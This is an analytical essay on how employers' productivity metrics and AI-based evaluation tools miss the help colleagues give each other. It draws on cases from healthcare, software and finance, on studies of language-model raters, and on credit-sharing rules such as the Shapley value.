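Kaiser says that it doesn't use average handling time to assess performance and that people review its tools' output. Seven nurses are too few to show how common these experiences are, and the nurses' union was about to negotiate a new contract in which AI was likely to be an issue. One of the seven, a union steward, said she hadn't seen anyone lose their job over long calls. Still, nurses who believe that call time counts may cut calls short whether or not Kaiser uses it to assess them.

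According to the nurses, Kaiser also uses software that predicts each day whether they are being unproductive or answering calls too slowly. This could affect help between colleagues more directly, because a nurse who talks a colleague through a distressing case before taking the next call might be classed as slow.

### Points for visiting the dying

Comforting a patient is part of a nurse's core work, so a score that discourages it is mainly a poor measure of task performance. The same is true of the points that Allina Health, a non-profit organisation in Minnesota, gave its hospice chaplains. According to *The Rise of the Worker Productivity Score*, a New York Times investigation (Kantor and Sundaram, 2022), Allina tightened its productivity rules in August 2020. Each morning, chaplains entered in a spreadsheet the number of points they expected to earn, and each evening software calculated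 whether they had met their goals.

Chaplains could earn as little as one point for visiting a dying patient. They earned 1.75 points for taking part in a funeral and 0.25 for phoning grieving relatives. They could earn points faster at a nursing home than by visiting a patient who lived alone on the edge of the city. Heather Thonvold sometimes looked in on a sleeping patient and asked the nurse about any concerns, which counted as a visit. She and a fellow chaplain, Margo Richardson, quit in the summer of 2021 because they felt the metrics kept them from doing their job properly.

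The chaplains also looked after each other. Colleagues invited Thonvold to five potluck meals in the first month, and one sometimes played the guitar for the others. Such support probably helps people stay in a job that involves constant grief. The points that Kantor and Sundaram mention were all for work with patients and families, so a chaplain earned none for helping a struggling colleague.

Allina had a reasonable motive for counting visits, because workloads differed widely between chaplains. If one chaplain makes few visits, colleagues have to make more, and a count can reveal that. Allina's director of hospice called the project a success, saying that workloads were more balanced and that patient satisfaction and staff engagement had both risen. The reported rise in engagement is evidence against the idea that the points ruined morale, but engagement scores can also rise because unhappy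 people leave, and the published figures don't separate improved morale from departures.

At UnitedHealth, a large American health company, software counted some social workers as idle while they were with patients. Their laptops recorded idle time whenever they stopped typing for more than a short while, for example during a sensitive conversation or a visit to a drug treatment centre. Jessica Hornig, who supervised about two dozen social workers and therapists, said that appraisals rated them from 1 to 5 on how long they were digitally active and that the rating affected their pay. Her team spent hours each week compiling other records to prove they had been working. The company said it considers several factors and that no single measure can fully assess a person's performance.

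Another UnitedHealth employee, who worked on insurance letters, said that managers reminded staff to jiggle their mice during meetings and training sessions. The software evidently recorded time spent learning as idle, and would presumably have done the same for time spent teaching. The managers knew about this fault but couldn't fix it, so they helped staff get around it.

It is unclear whether Allina or UnitedHealth has since changed its system. Similar complaints spread to other employers, and some hospice workers turned to unions. Minnesota Reformer (2023) reported on three agencies with union campaigns, where workers all described pressure to see more patients more quickly. One social worker said her caseload had doubled and she visited each patient half as often.

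Professional bodies have no agreed alternative standard. *Productivity Benchmarking in Palliative Care*, guidance from CAPC, an American organisation that promotes palliative care, warns that targets which put volume first endanger staff and patients. It cites a survey in which clinicians averaged about 2,100 units of billable work a year, and a programme that set its benchmark at 4,250. A clinician who spends an hour supporting a colleague could therefore be well above one employer's target and far below another's.

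### Mentoring away from the keyboard

Carol Kraemer, a finance executive whom Kantor and Sundaram interviewed, lost pay for work that her employer's software didn't detect. She earned $200 an hour, but only for time when the software recorded her working at her computer. She oversaw more than a dozen people, and mentoring them didn't always leave a digital trace. To get paid for work away from the screen, she had to ask a manager to approve it.

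Monitoring software divided one worker's day into ten-minute periods and took a picture at an unpredictable moment in each. If the picture showed her away from her desk, she could lose ten minutes' pay, or about $33. An hour of conversation with a junior colleague could therefore cost her $200 unless she claimed the time and somebody approved it. She sometimes did pointless tasks to produce clicks. After leaving, she sued the company that ran the system for unpaid wages and settled the case.

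Supporters of the software said that it exposed real abuses, such as people passing their work on to somebody cheaper, and let managers look at results instead of impressions. But clicks aren't results either, and an employer that wants to know whether Kraemer's team is well managed could look at the team's performance without taking photographs.

### A programmer who scored zero

Software teams keep detailed records of who finished what, but these records can leave out almost all the help that colleagues give each other. In *The Worst Programmer I Know*, Dan North describes working with Tim Mackinnon at a large bank that had started to measure each programmer by "stories" delivered, meaning small pieces of finished functionality. The department's manager had chosen not to count lines of code because people can easily inflate them. Programmers put their names against the stories they took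 on, and Mackinnon scored zero week after week.

Mackinnon scored zero because he never took a story of his own. He spent each day working alongside a different teammate, guiding the less experienced ones and exchanging ideas with the senior ones. The manager wanted to replace him, but North refused and invited the manager to watch the team. Mackinnon stayed, and the bank quietly dropped individual scores for that team and tracked its joint results.

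This is one friendly colleague's account, and nobody measured how the team would have done without Mackinnon. A programmer who sits with others all day might also slow them down. The anecdote still shows how a carefully chosen metric can fail. The bank measured finished functionality, which it valued, but gave all the credit to the programmer whose name was on the story. Correcting the score took somebody who knew the work, a manager willing to come and look, and enough standing to refuse an instruction.

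A public dispute about such metrics broke out in August 2023, when the consulting firm McKinsey published *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity*. The article argues that companies measure software development far less than other functions, such as sales, and that this must now change because company leaders need to know whether they are using their most valuable people well. McKinsey acknowledges that measuring developers' productivity is difficult but doesn't accept that only trained engineers can judge it.

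McKinsey describes a company that reorganised how its strongest programmers worked because they were spending what McKinsey considers "excessive time" in design meetings and coordinating with other teams. Modern Leader, a site for engineering managers, quotes the passage as a sign that McKinsey misunderstands the job. The company may have been right, if other people could have run those meetings just as well. But a record of hours can't settle that, because it doesn't show what would have gone wrong without the meetings, and it would also have made Ana's 25 minutes at the packing bench look excessive.

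Two programmers, Gergely Orosz and Kent Beck, wrote a joint reply to McKinsey. In the first part, *Measuring developer productivity?*, Orosz warns that measurement has a serious drawback, because people change their behaviour to suit whatever their employer measures and rewards. In the second part, Beck objects that McKinsey measures activity rather than productivity in a business sense. LeadDev's *What McKinsey got wrong about developer productivity* (2023) also reports their criticism that the four metrics McKinsey added capture effort and output but not outcomes.

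North, who published his own point-by-point review of McKinsey's article, goes further and thinks it is wrong to measure individuals in a team at all. He compares it to measuring single pistons instead of how the engine runs. That seems too strong, because companies have to decide whom to promote, and if they measure nothing about individuals, they rely on impressions that vary a good deal between managers. North's own defence of Mackinnon was a judgement about an individual, based on watching him work.

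### What changes when AI writes the code?

Where AI writes most of the code, the amount each programmer produces is a worse measure of what they contributed, because a high count may mostly reflect how many AI agents they run. The scarcer contributions are deciding what to build, checking whether the result is right and teaching colleagues to do both.

Suppose Priya submits 40 changes in a week, nearly all written by AI, and Sam submits ten. Sam also spends ten hours reviewing 30 of Priya's changes, at 20 minutes each, and finds serious faults in three. Counting submitted changes gives Priya four times as much credit as Sam, including credit for the three in which Sam found faults. If reviewing is the bottleneck, the count also rewards Priya for extra changes that take up more of Sam's time without getting finished work out any sooner.

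Code reviews leave records, because the tools that store code log who commented on a change and who approved it. But decisions often happen in conversation, and a decision not to build something leaves no code to count. AI can also take over part of the reviewing, so the share that people do will keep changing. One manager told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that some contact centres already ask highly skilled workers to review AI suggestions and write better ones, which turns an informal contribution into an assigned task.

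Teaching could become less important in some ways. A newcomer can ask an AI system many of the questions they would once have asked Mackinnon, and today's models can answer far more of them than the assistant in the support study could. Colleagues probably matter most for questions the AI can't answer, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design.

Managers outside software have the same difficulty. In a survey of 200 directors and senior managers in Singapore (AsiaOne, *Performance appraisals*, 2026), 63% said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution, and half were spending more time reviewing and guiding their team's work. Of those who had changed how they evaluate staff, 79% gave more weight to how well people prompt AI and 75% to how often they use it, but only 63% to critical thinking.

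The work-software company monday.com, which sells tools for tracking who did what, commissioned the survey. Its regional vice-president suggests assessing people at the points where they frame the problem, challenge the output or make the final decision. This would give Sam some credit for finding the three faults, but it would still leave out a colleague who had taught Sam how to find them.

### What goes into a performance review?

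AI now has several uses in performance reviews, and its inputs range from a manager's notes to an employee's entire written output. The simplest use is drafting. In a Headway survey of 1,000 managers, cited in TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, though the two may not be comparable.

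Other tools produce a rating themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool to Evaluate Worker Performance* (2024) reported that the business-software company Rippling launched one called Talent Signal in September 2024. It analyses what new employees produced in their first 90 days and marks some of these employees as "High Potential" or "Pay Attention", with links to examples a manager can check. Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal* presents this as a remedy for reviews that depend on one manager's opinion, and says the tool won't replace managers.

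Some employers also grade how people use AI. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, Stoller (2026) describes how managers at the cybersecurity company Mimecast now consider AI use in reviews. AI agents send managers regular reports on how each employee uses AI and how efficiently the employee uses tokens, the units AI companies use to measure the text a model processes. The company gives no credit for time saved. It wants employees to rethink how they work, and about half have set themselves a goal for the year, such as earning a certificate.

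| Practice | What goes in | Is help for colleagues included? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted reviews | Whatever the manager supplies | Only if the manager mentions it |
| Talent Signal, according to Rippling | Source code, sales-call transcripts, and emails and chats with customers | Not listed |
| Talent Signal, according to Bersin | Also peer reviews, closed deals and cases, and the employer's own values | Possibly |
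| Grading of AI use at Mimecast | Reports on AI use and token efficiency, and personal AI goals | Not listed |

A drafting tool can make a review sound thorough without adding anything the manager didn't know. If Ana's supervisor never saw the lesson with Tomas, the review will leave it out, however fluently it describes her pick rate. Drafting could still help if the software prompted her supervisor to name the people she had helped that year, or if the supervisor used the time saved to talk to her colleagues.

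Accounts of Talent Signal differ. The industry analyst Josh Bersin, who appeared on stage at the launch, lists peer reviews among the inputs, though for engineers these may only be comments on each other's code. Bersin (2024) adds in *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?* that an employer can teach the tool to value collaboration, but this would help only if the material it analyses shows collaboration. Emails to customers may show that a support agent is kind and clear, but they reveal little about whether the agent answers colleagues' questions.

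Because of the 90-day limit, the tool rates new employees while they are mostly receiving help, so a "High Potential" rating may partly reflect a good teacher. If Tomas worked in an office, Ana's lessons could earn him the rating, but she would get nothing from the tool because she is long past her first 90 days. Bersin also reports that the system ranks people within a team, which would give newcomers who joined together a reason to keep useful advice to themselves.

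Rippling has since replaced Talent Signal's web page with one for its general review software, so it is unclear whether the tool is still on sale. Rippling's *Performance management software for building high-performing teams* describes feedback from colleagues, whom employees can nominate with a manager's approval. This is a much more direct way to find out who helps, because the people who received the help can report it, although employees will tend to nominate colleagues who like them.

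At Mimecast, the AI agents also flag "champions" for managers to praise on team calls. This might encourage people who are good with AI to share what they know, but the reports cover how each person uses AI, not whom they have taught. Mimecast ties bonuses partly to company-wide results, which at least doesn't punish anyone for helping, but the incentive to help is weak in a large company. If one person's advice adds $1,000 to a bonus pool that 1,000 employees share equally, the adviser gets $1.

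## Can AI that reads messages and meetings detect help?

AI can detect much of the help people give in writing, but it misses what they say in person unless somebody records it. It is also a poor guide to what the help was worth. Even partial detection could be an improvement, because managers also miss a lot of help. *Collaborative Overload* (Cross, Rebele and Grant, 2016) reports that in most of the more than 300 organisations studied, 3% to 5% of employees supplied 20% to 35% of the collaboration that added value. When the researchers identified the strongest collaborators, at least half of the names typically surprised the organisation's leaders.

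In a company of 1,000 people, that would mean 30 to 50 unusually valuable collaborators, of whom 15 to 25 or more would come as a surprise. The exact percentages are uncertain because the business magazine article doesn't explain how the researchers decided which collaboration added value. They also found that organisations considered only about half of their top collaborators to be top performers. Some of the others had been overlooked, but some were doing worse at their own jobs because so many people wanted their help.

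Employers can look for such people in three main ways:

| Method | What goes in | What the software does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network analysis | Emails, calendars, or survey answers about whom people turn to | Links two people if their contact passes a threshold, then compares everyone's links | A map of who depends on whom |
| Peer recognition | Thank-you posts, points and nominations from colleagues | Adds them up for each employee | A total or a ranking |
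| Language models | Messages, code reviews, meeting transcripts or written appraisals | Compares the text with a description or examples of helpful behaviour | A label for each message or a score for each person |

### Mapping who turns to whom

The simplest network analysis counts the emails between each pair of employees. Another takes the geometric mean of the number of messages sent in each direction, so if a manager sends somebody 100 announcements and gets no reply, their link scores √(100 × 0) = 0. A third compares each link with the strongest one.

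*Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps* (Wuchty and Uzzi, 2011) tested all three methods at a professional services firm, using six months of email and lists of the contacts that employees considered important. At their best settings, the methods found 75% to 84% of these contacts, but they also linked 12% to 23% of the pairs who had not named each other. These error rates produce many false links because most pairs of employees are not close contacts. If 100 out of 1,000 pairs were close contacts, the method with the lowest error rate would find 75 of them and wrongly link about 110 other pairs.

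The number of emails was a poor sign of closeness. Friends sent each other fewer emails than people who hadn't named each other at all, but they replied faster, after an average of 6.8 hours compared with 49.2. Reply times could therefore improve the map, though a quick reply may only mean that the sender is important.

A link also doesn't show that anybody helped. People may write to a colleague for advice, or because they can't proceed without that colleague's signature. Cross and colleagues describe two employees at another professional services firm, whom they call Vernell and Sharon. Vernell received requests from 95 people and Sharon from 89, so a count of links would put Vernell slightly ahead. But when the researchers asked, 40% of Sharon's contacts said they needed more of her time, compared with 18% of Vernell's. Cross and colleagues find that once this share passes about 25%, the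 individual and the group both perform worse, and the individual becomes more likely to resign. A manager who only counted Sharon's emails would not learn that she is past that point.

Network analysis seems most useful for decisions where a rough answer is better than none. During an acquisition, one life sciences company used it to find influential employees who had no formal authority, so it could offer them the retention bonuses that a consultancy had recommended only for leaders. Finding a few extra people is much easier than scoring everyone fairly.

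### Counting thanks

Peer recognition asks the people who were helped to report it, so Tomas could report Ana's lesson even if nobody else in the depot noticed it. The best evidence that thanks identify valuable helpers is Oettl's study of immunologists, which used printed acknowledgements. But those weren't part of a bonus scheme, so authors had less reason to trade thanks.

Some employers already base rewards on colleagues' opinions or on records of joint work. Cross and colleagues describe an investment bank where only people rated as strong collaborators by a range of coworkers can get the best promotions and bonuses. But the bank sees collaboration mainly as a way to sell more to clients, so Ana's kind of help might not count. When the glass manufacturer Corning decides which scientists get a job and a laboratory for life, it considers whether they have been supporting authors on colleagues'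 patents. Supporting authorship is harder to fake than a thank-you post, but few jobs produce patents.

Counting thank-you messages favours people with many contacts, because it measures how many people are grateful, which may have little to do with how much they gained. If one in ten of Vernell's 95 contacts posted a thank-you message each year, he would get nine or ten. Someone who spent the same year training a single newcomer would probably get one.

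Software that adds up colleagues' thanks or ratings also reproduces any bias in them. If men get more credit than women for the same help, as in Heilman and Chen's experiments, the total would include that difference but make it harder to notice.

### Finding mentoring in code reviews

Software can also analyse what people write. In *Implicit Mentoring*, Feng, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) searched for teaching in code reviews, where programmers comment on each other's proposed changes. They counted a comment as mentoring if it gave a suggestion, an instruction or help with an error and also explained the reason. Two of the researchers labelled 384 comments by hand and used them to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. In tests, 87% of its mentoring labels were correct, and it found 90% of the mentoring comments the researchers had identified.

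The researchers then ran the classifier on 511,314 comments from 37 open-source projects. About 27% of the 107,895 proposed changes had received some mentoring, and 63% of the people who commented on others' work had given some. Only half of the mentoring comments came from someone who had joined the project at least six months before the person they were advising, and 16% came from someone who had joined at least six months after. An employer who credited only senior staff for teaching would therefore have missed much of it.

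About 31% of women's comments included mentoring, compared with 16% of men's. But the comparison includes only 42 women, and the researchers used software to infer gender from names.

A classifier like this could give Sam, who reviews Priya's AI-written code, some of the credit that a count of submitted changes leaves out. Language models can now do similar sorting from a written description, without hundreds of labelled examples. Deciding what deserves credit is the difficult part. If Sam writes only "this deletes customer records", the comment may prevent a disaster without counting as mentoring, while a paragraph explaining where to put blank lines would count. Feng and colleagues measured whether reviewers explained themselves, but an employer who wanted to pay for good reviewing would also need to know whether anyone learned from the explanation or avoided a fault because of it.

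### How closely do models agree with people?

Language models rate written work about as well as people do, but are weaker at judging how people interact. *From Text to Insight* (2026) compared several models with human raters on written tasks, using a panel of experts as the standard. In *Taking It Easy*, Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer (2024) used models to score written comments from performance appraisals.

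Three other studies come closer to examining teamwork. *CLARA* (2026) tested a dashboard that uses a language model to rate collaboration. *AI-Based Assessment of Non-Technical Skills in Prehospital Simulations* (2025) had ChatGPT-4o rate paramedic students from transcripts of five-minute simulated emergencies. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash infer personality traits from short online group discussions.

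| Study | What the model rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Text to Insight* | 744 pieces of written work | Correlation with experts up to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for pooled human ratings |
| Speer and colleagues | Appraisal comments from six sources | GPT-4's correlation was 0.84 with expert readers and 0.61 with the numerical ratings in the same appraisals |
| *CLARA* | Collaboration, on a 100-point scale | 8.8 points from the human average, while individual people differed from each other by 10.3 |
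| *AI-Based Assessment of Non-Technical Skills in Prehospital Simulations* | 32 pairs of students, on five skills | Agreement with instructors from −0.15 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect |
| *From Tasks to Traits* | 363 people in group discussions | Correlation with personality and intelligence tests from 0.07 to 0.20 |

The high figures for appraisals don't show that a model can find help. Speer and colleagues had a model score overall performance from managers' written comments alone, so it could not find help that a manager left out. Those comments may also become less informative as managers use AI to write them, which JPMorgan now allows, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025). The American Association for Physician Leadership warns that AI-drafted reviews converge on the same tone.

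In *CLARA*, the model's ratings were 14% closer to the average of two people's ratings than two individuals' ratings were to each other. This is less favourable to the model than it looks, because people's random errors partly cancel out in an average. A model with errors as large as one person's would still be about 13% closer. The model therefore seems about as accurate as one human rater, which is respectable, but it did worse than people at rating how much each person contributed, the dimension that matters most for giving credit.

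In the paramedic study, GPT-4o's agreement with instructors on communication was below chance, and it scored the students about 1.4 points higher than the instructors did on a scale from 1 to 5. This is not surprising, because the marking guide covered tone of voice, eye contact and facial expression, and a transcript contains none of them. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one that can process video might do much better, but an employer would then have to film people at work.

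*From Tasks to Traits* shows that a model's personality scores can be consistent but wrong. Scores from repeated runs agreed closely but barely matched the personality tests. Human raters mostly did no better, so a short discussion probably reveals little about personality. The study also found that relying on the model's scores would disadvantage one gender.

### Generous, cautious and hard to check

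Like human raters, models can give too few low marks. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of about 500 large American companies and told it to put the worst fifth in the lowest category. It put only one person there, or 0.2%. When it rated five executives at once, the share rose only to 0.8%.

The model did much better when it had an objective measure of performance. In an earlier experiment, people rated online workers after seeing how many words each had decoded correctly on one of ten pages. When the rating determined the worker's bonus, they rated workers almost 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. The bonus did not raise the ratings of the model, which was given the same information, and its ratings were on average 9 to 13 points closer than people's to the workers' true results.

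Rilke and Sliwka found the largest improvement where the employer already had a count of correct work, but employers usually have no such count for help between colleagues. If AI measures output more accurately but not help, employers may raise the bonus for output and get less help, as in the multitask model.

Choosing a different model can also change the result. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) had nine models rate ten sample answers to job-interview questions, including one about conflict with a teammate. On that question, GPT-5.4-pro always chose "Leaning No Hire" and GPT-5.4-mini always chose "Leaning Hire". An employee whose score changed after a software update would have good reason to object. Across all 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire". Some of this clustering may be justified, because the answers came from a popular interview guide and may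 have been similar in quality. The study had no human ratings for comparison.

Models can also agree with each other and be wrong. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) found that four models matched human ratings of themes in open-ended text 76% to 79% of the time, and that the models agreed with each other more than with people. An employer who uses one model to check another may therefore miss mistakes that both make.

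### Help that leaves no trace

Better models would still have little data to analyze, because so much work goes unrecorded. In *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Meluso, Casari and colleagues (2024) surveyed 142 people who work on open-source software. Respondents estimated that about two in three of their tasks were invisible to others or visible to only one other person, though the estimates changed somewhat with the wording of the survey. Open-source projects keep unusually complete public records, so ordinary workplaces may well record even less.

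These systems also have more data on some employees than on others. CMSWire describes an analysis in which the busiest 10% of employees accounted for 42% of the time spent in calls and online meetings, while 18% of employees had no online meeting time in six months. Some of that 18% may talk to colleagues in person all day. Tim Mackinnon, the programmer who scored zero because he spent his days working beside teammates, might score zero again on a system that uses chat messages to detect help.

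This could leave some helpers worse off than having no measure. If a depot counts only picked items, the count clearly doesn't measure who helps. If the depot adds a "teamwork" score based on written messages, Ana's low score will look like evidence that she doesn't help, when it only shows that she talks to Tomas instead of writing to him.

Prevented problems are even harder to assess. Suppose Ana had sorted out the mix-up at the packing bench by message. A language model could find the exchange, but valuing it would require someone to estimate how likely the two pallets were to go to the wrong dock without her help. The packers might have noticed anyway. Meluso and colleagues point out that specialised work is often the least visible because experts spare others from having to know how it is done. As someone gets better at keeping trouble away from colleagues, those colleagues may see less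 to thank them for.

### What happens once help earns points?

When employees know that software is used to detect help, some will make sure their own help is visible to it. In *Understanding the “Dark Side” of Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, Bolino describes research in which employees use citizenship behaviour to manage the impression they make. Some programmers in Feng and colleagues' survey said they did this. One mentored others for "karma in the project", with the usual aim of gaining a more senior role.

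A newcomer who gets a clear explanation benefits from it even if the mentor only wanted to impress people. The desire to impress becomes a problem when looking helpful takes less effort than helping. An employee could answer questions only in public channels, or add a needless explanation to every code review. If everyone can award colleagues $10 in points each month, two friends who swap their points gain $120 a year each without helping each other. The Amazon workers who scanned one book ten times show how quickly people can learn to create a record of work without doing the work.

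AI makes such displays easier to produce. An agent can write a patient, detailed comment on every change a team submits, so a system that credits explanations could reward whoever runs the most agents. Asking recipients what helped them would be a better check than counting comments, though friends could still vouch for each other.

Paying for help might also weaken people's wish to give it. In the small model of effort, suppose the employer adds a reward a for each unit of help. Help then becomes:

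h = (m + a − γb)/(1 − γ²)

The reward increases help only if it is larger than the loss of satisfaction it causes. With γ = 0.5, a bonus rate b of 0.7 and satisfaction m of 0.6, a worker gives 0.33 units of help without the reward. A reward of 0.1 raises this to 0.47 if m stays the same. But if being paid makes helping feel like a transaction and m falls to 0.45, help drops to 0.27.

Incomplete detection makes this worse. The employer pays only for the help that the software finds, but workers may get less satisfaction from all the help they give. Written advice could then increase while quiet conversations became rarer, and the employer's figures would show only the increase. Bolino also links citizenship behaviour to moral licensing, in which people feel freer to behave worse after doing something good. Someone who has earned this month's helping points might feel entitled to ignore the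 next request.

The size of these effects in practice is uncertain. Sandvik and colleagues' call-centre trial is slightly reassuring, because agents who had both meetings and prizes did about as well as those who had only meetings. However, the prizes rewarded joint sales, not the advice itself. For now, it seems safer to use detected help to prompt managers to look further than to calculate bonuses. If software suggests that 20 people might be unusually helpful, a manager can ask their colleagues, and a false lead wastes only the time taken by a short conversation.

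### What would an employer have to listen to?

Finding more help requires monitoring more conversations. Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks already use software from the AI firm Aware to analyse employees' messages, according to 2024 reporting cited by Fast Company Middle East. The researcher König reviewed studies of employee monitoring in 2025 and found little evidence that electronic surveillance improved performance, according to Scientific American. Close surveillance can also make people less willing to help, so monitoring could reduce the help it was meant to detect.

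Crediting a helper also reveals who needed help. A record that Ana taught Tomas to handle damaged labels shows that he didn't know how. This may not matter in his first week, but an employee of ten years might rather struggle alone than have a question logged. Bolino notes that employees are sometimes reluctant to accept help from colleagues even without such a record. An employer could limit the harm by barring managers from using requests for help in appraisals, though employees would have to trust it to enforce the ban.

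Help that improves morale is the hardest kind to detect. To credit Ana for encouraging the colleague at the packing bench, a system would need to record what she said and estimate how the colleague felt before and after. EU law largely prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work. Even where such systems are legal, their results would be easy to misread. Two nurses who complain bitterly about a shift may be keeping each other from resigning, but software that rates the tone of their messages would probably classify the exchange as negative.

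People also need some conversations that their employer can't score. Meluso and colleagues acknowledge that invisible work can protect workers' privacy and autonomy, although they want more of it to be visible. Someone who has just been told off may speak honestly to Ana because the conversation will stay private. An employer that wants to know who keeps a team's spirits up could instead use a voluntary survey to ask its members whom they turn to after a bad day. The answers would be incomplete and would favour popular people, but the employer wouldn't have to collect anyone's private conversations.

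## What objective would give this work its due?

In principle, the right objective is each person's effect on the team's result, including what they add to their colleagues' work. Employers can rarely determine this effect for one person, so they will usually do better with a mix of simpler rules that don't depend on it.

In a hypothetical team of three, A and B would each produce 10 units a day without C. C produces only 4, but C's advice and coordination raise A's and B's output by 5 each, so the team makes 15 + 15 + 4 = 34. A metric that counts each person's own output credits A and B with 15 each and C with only 4. C looks like the weakest member by far, even though A and B would make only 20 without C.

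### Dividing up 34 units

Researchers who train teams of robots or AI agents have the same problem, and they have two main solutions. The first is the difference reward:

difference reward = the team's result − the result it would have had without the person

Without C, the team makes 20, so C's difference reward is 34 − 20 = 14. Without A, B still makes 15 and C makes 4, so A's reward is 34 − 19 = 15, and B's is the same. The three rewards add up to 44 because the 10 extra units that A and B make when C is there count twice, once for the person who produced them and once for C. An employer therefore can't use difference rewards to divide a fixed sum, but it can pay each person a percentage of their difference reward.

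The second solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the members join one at a time, each can be credited with the increase in the total when they join. That increase depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 14 |
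| A, C, B | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| B, C, A | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| C, A, B | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Average | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9 |

The averages add up to 34. In effect, C shares the gain from each piece of help equally with the person who received it. This makes the Shapley value a good way to divide a fixed bonus pool, especially if people are likely to argue about fairness.

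The Shapley value is less good at encouraging people to help. Suppose C could stop helping and produce 10 units alone. The team's result would fall from 34 to 30, but C's Shapley value would rise from 9 to 10. Helping adds 14 units to the team's result (C's own 4 and the 10 extra), so C should help unless C could produce more than 14 alone. The last column of the next table shows this limit under each rule.

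| Rule | A | B | C | Total | C gets more credit for helping unless C could make more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | 15 | 15 | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 12.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 34 | 9 |
| Difference reward | 15 | 15 | 14 | 44 | 14 |
| Equal shares | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 34 | 14 |

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that the Shapley value shares this weakness with every credit rule that meets three conditions: the credits add up to the result, people who could never contribute get nothing, and overlapping contributions earn no extra credit when counted together. When someone can choose between several ways of getting a job done, no such rule can guarantee that the choice that earns the most credit is the best one for the group. In the worst case, it is worth only a tiny fraction of the best one. For example, a programmer who writes a poor component gets all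 the credit for it, but one who uses a colleague's excellent component may get none.

Difference rewards avoid the problem here by giving up the first condition, that the credits add up to the result. As long as C's choice doesn't affect what A and B would make without C, anything that adds a unit to the team's result adds a unit to C's reward.

Difference rewards can still seem unfair. If Ana and a packer would each have noticed the two misdirected pallets, the depot would have been fine with either one absent, so each gets a difference reward of zero. If it took both to fix the problem, each gets credit for the full value. The Shapley value would give each half in both cases.

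Some evidence suggests that difference rewards work well when a computer can calculate them. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) compared them with a reward shared by the whole group and with individual rewards designed by hand. Robots trained with difference rewards learned faster and ended up performing better than those trained with the shared reward. The hand-designed rewards led to a biased strategy and worse performance. An employer who awards points for particular kinds of help is also designing rewards by hand, and should expect similar problems.

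### The result without C

An employer can see that the team made 34, but not that it would have made 20 without C. Calculating difference rewards for a team of 18 requires 18 such unobserved results, one with each member absent in turn. Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for each of the team's 262,144 possible subsets. Even for teams of AI agents, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) treats the exact calculation as intractable and removes one agent at a time instead.

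With AI agents, researchers can at least run the work again. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models that communicate only through a shared written record. They went back to a point in the record, replaced one message with an alternative, and let the rest of the team finish the task. Repeating this let them separate the message's value from random variation.

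Predicting a contribution's value works much less well than measuring it with repeated runs. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages in a two-agent team by running each one four times. This ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough one based on 16 runs, close to the 0.73 between two 16-run rankings. A model they trained to predict each message's value from the same runs reached only 0.29. Software that estimates an employee's contribution from activity records is also making a prediction, and the employer can't rerun the work to check it.

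The employer must also decide what "without C" means. If C left, the depot would presumably hire somebody else. Suppose the replacement, D, makes 10 units and helps nobody. The team would then make 30, so C is worth 4 units more than D, even though C is worth 14 more than a vacancy. The smaller number is the one that matters when deciding whether to keep C. An employer who relied on a counter would get even that decision wrong, because it would show D making 10 and C making 4.

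### Learning from people who change teams

Employers can estimate a person's effect on colleagues if people move between teams. When D replaces C for a week and the output of A and B falls from 15 to 10 each, the employer learns what C was adding. If A, B and C always work together, the records show 15, 15 and 4 every day, whether C is helping A and B or they could make 15 each without C. More data from the same team can't distinguish these two cases.

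In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first tested participants alone on memory, pattern recognition and an optimisation problem. They then randomly assigned each person to up to four different groups of three, which did similar tasks together. They used the individual scores to predict how well each group should do. Somebody whose groups kept beating the prediction, with different partners each time, counted as a good team player.

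The analysis covered 255 people in 343 groups. A team player one standard deviation better than average raised a group's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% as much as somebody equally far above average at the task itself. A test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes predicted who was a good team player, while IQ did not. The test's correlation was only 0.16, far too weak for judging one employee.

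The experiment also provides some of the better evidence on morale. In the memory task, most groups had each person memorise different material. People still remembered more when their teammates were good at recognising emotions, although those teammates had never seen the material. Groups with a good team player were also less likely to rush through the pattern task. Weidmann and Deming suggest that team players encourage others to try harder, but did not design the experiment to separate this from other explanations.

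Four groups were enough to show that team players exist, but not to identify them reliably. The reliability of one person's estimate after n teams is:

reliability = n × s² ÷ (n × s² + e²)

Here s is how much people's true effects differ, and e is how much teams differ for every other reason. With s at 0.13 and, for illustration, e at 0.5, four teams give a reliability of about 0.2, and reaching 0.8 takes about 60 teams. An employee who joined a new team every month would need five years, and might well have become a better or worse colleague by then.

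Professional basketball comes closer to having enough data, because the players on court change constantly during a game. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Price (2015), in *Productivity Spillovers in Team Production*, analysed 905,378 possessions (one team's turn with the ball) involving 656 NBA players. They estimated three abilities for each player: scoring, helping teammates score, and defending. They could separate the first two because they knew who was on the court and who scored.

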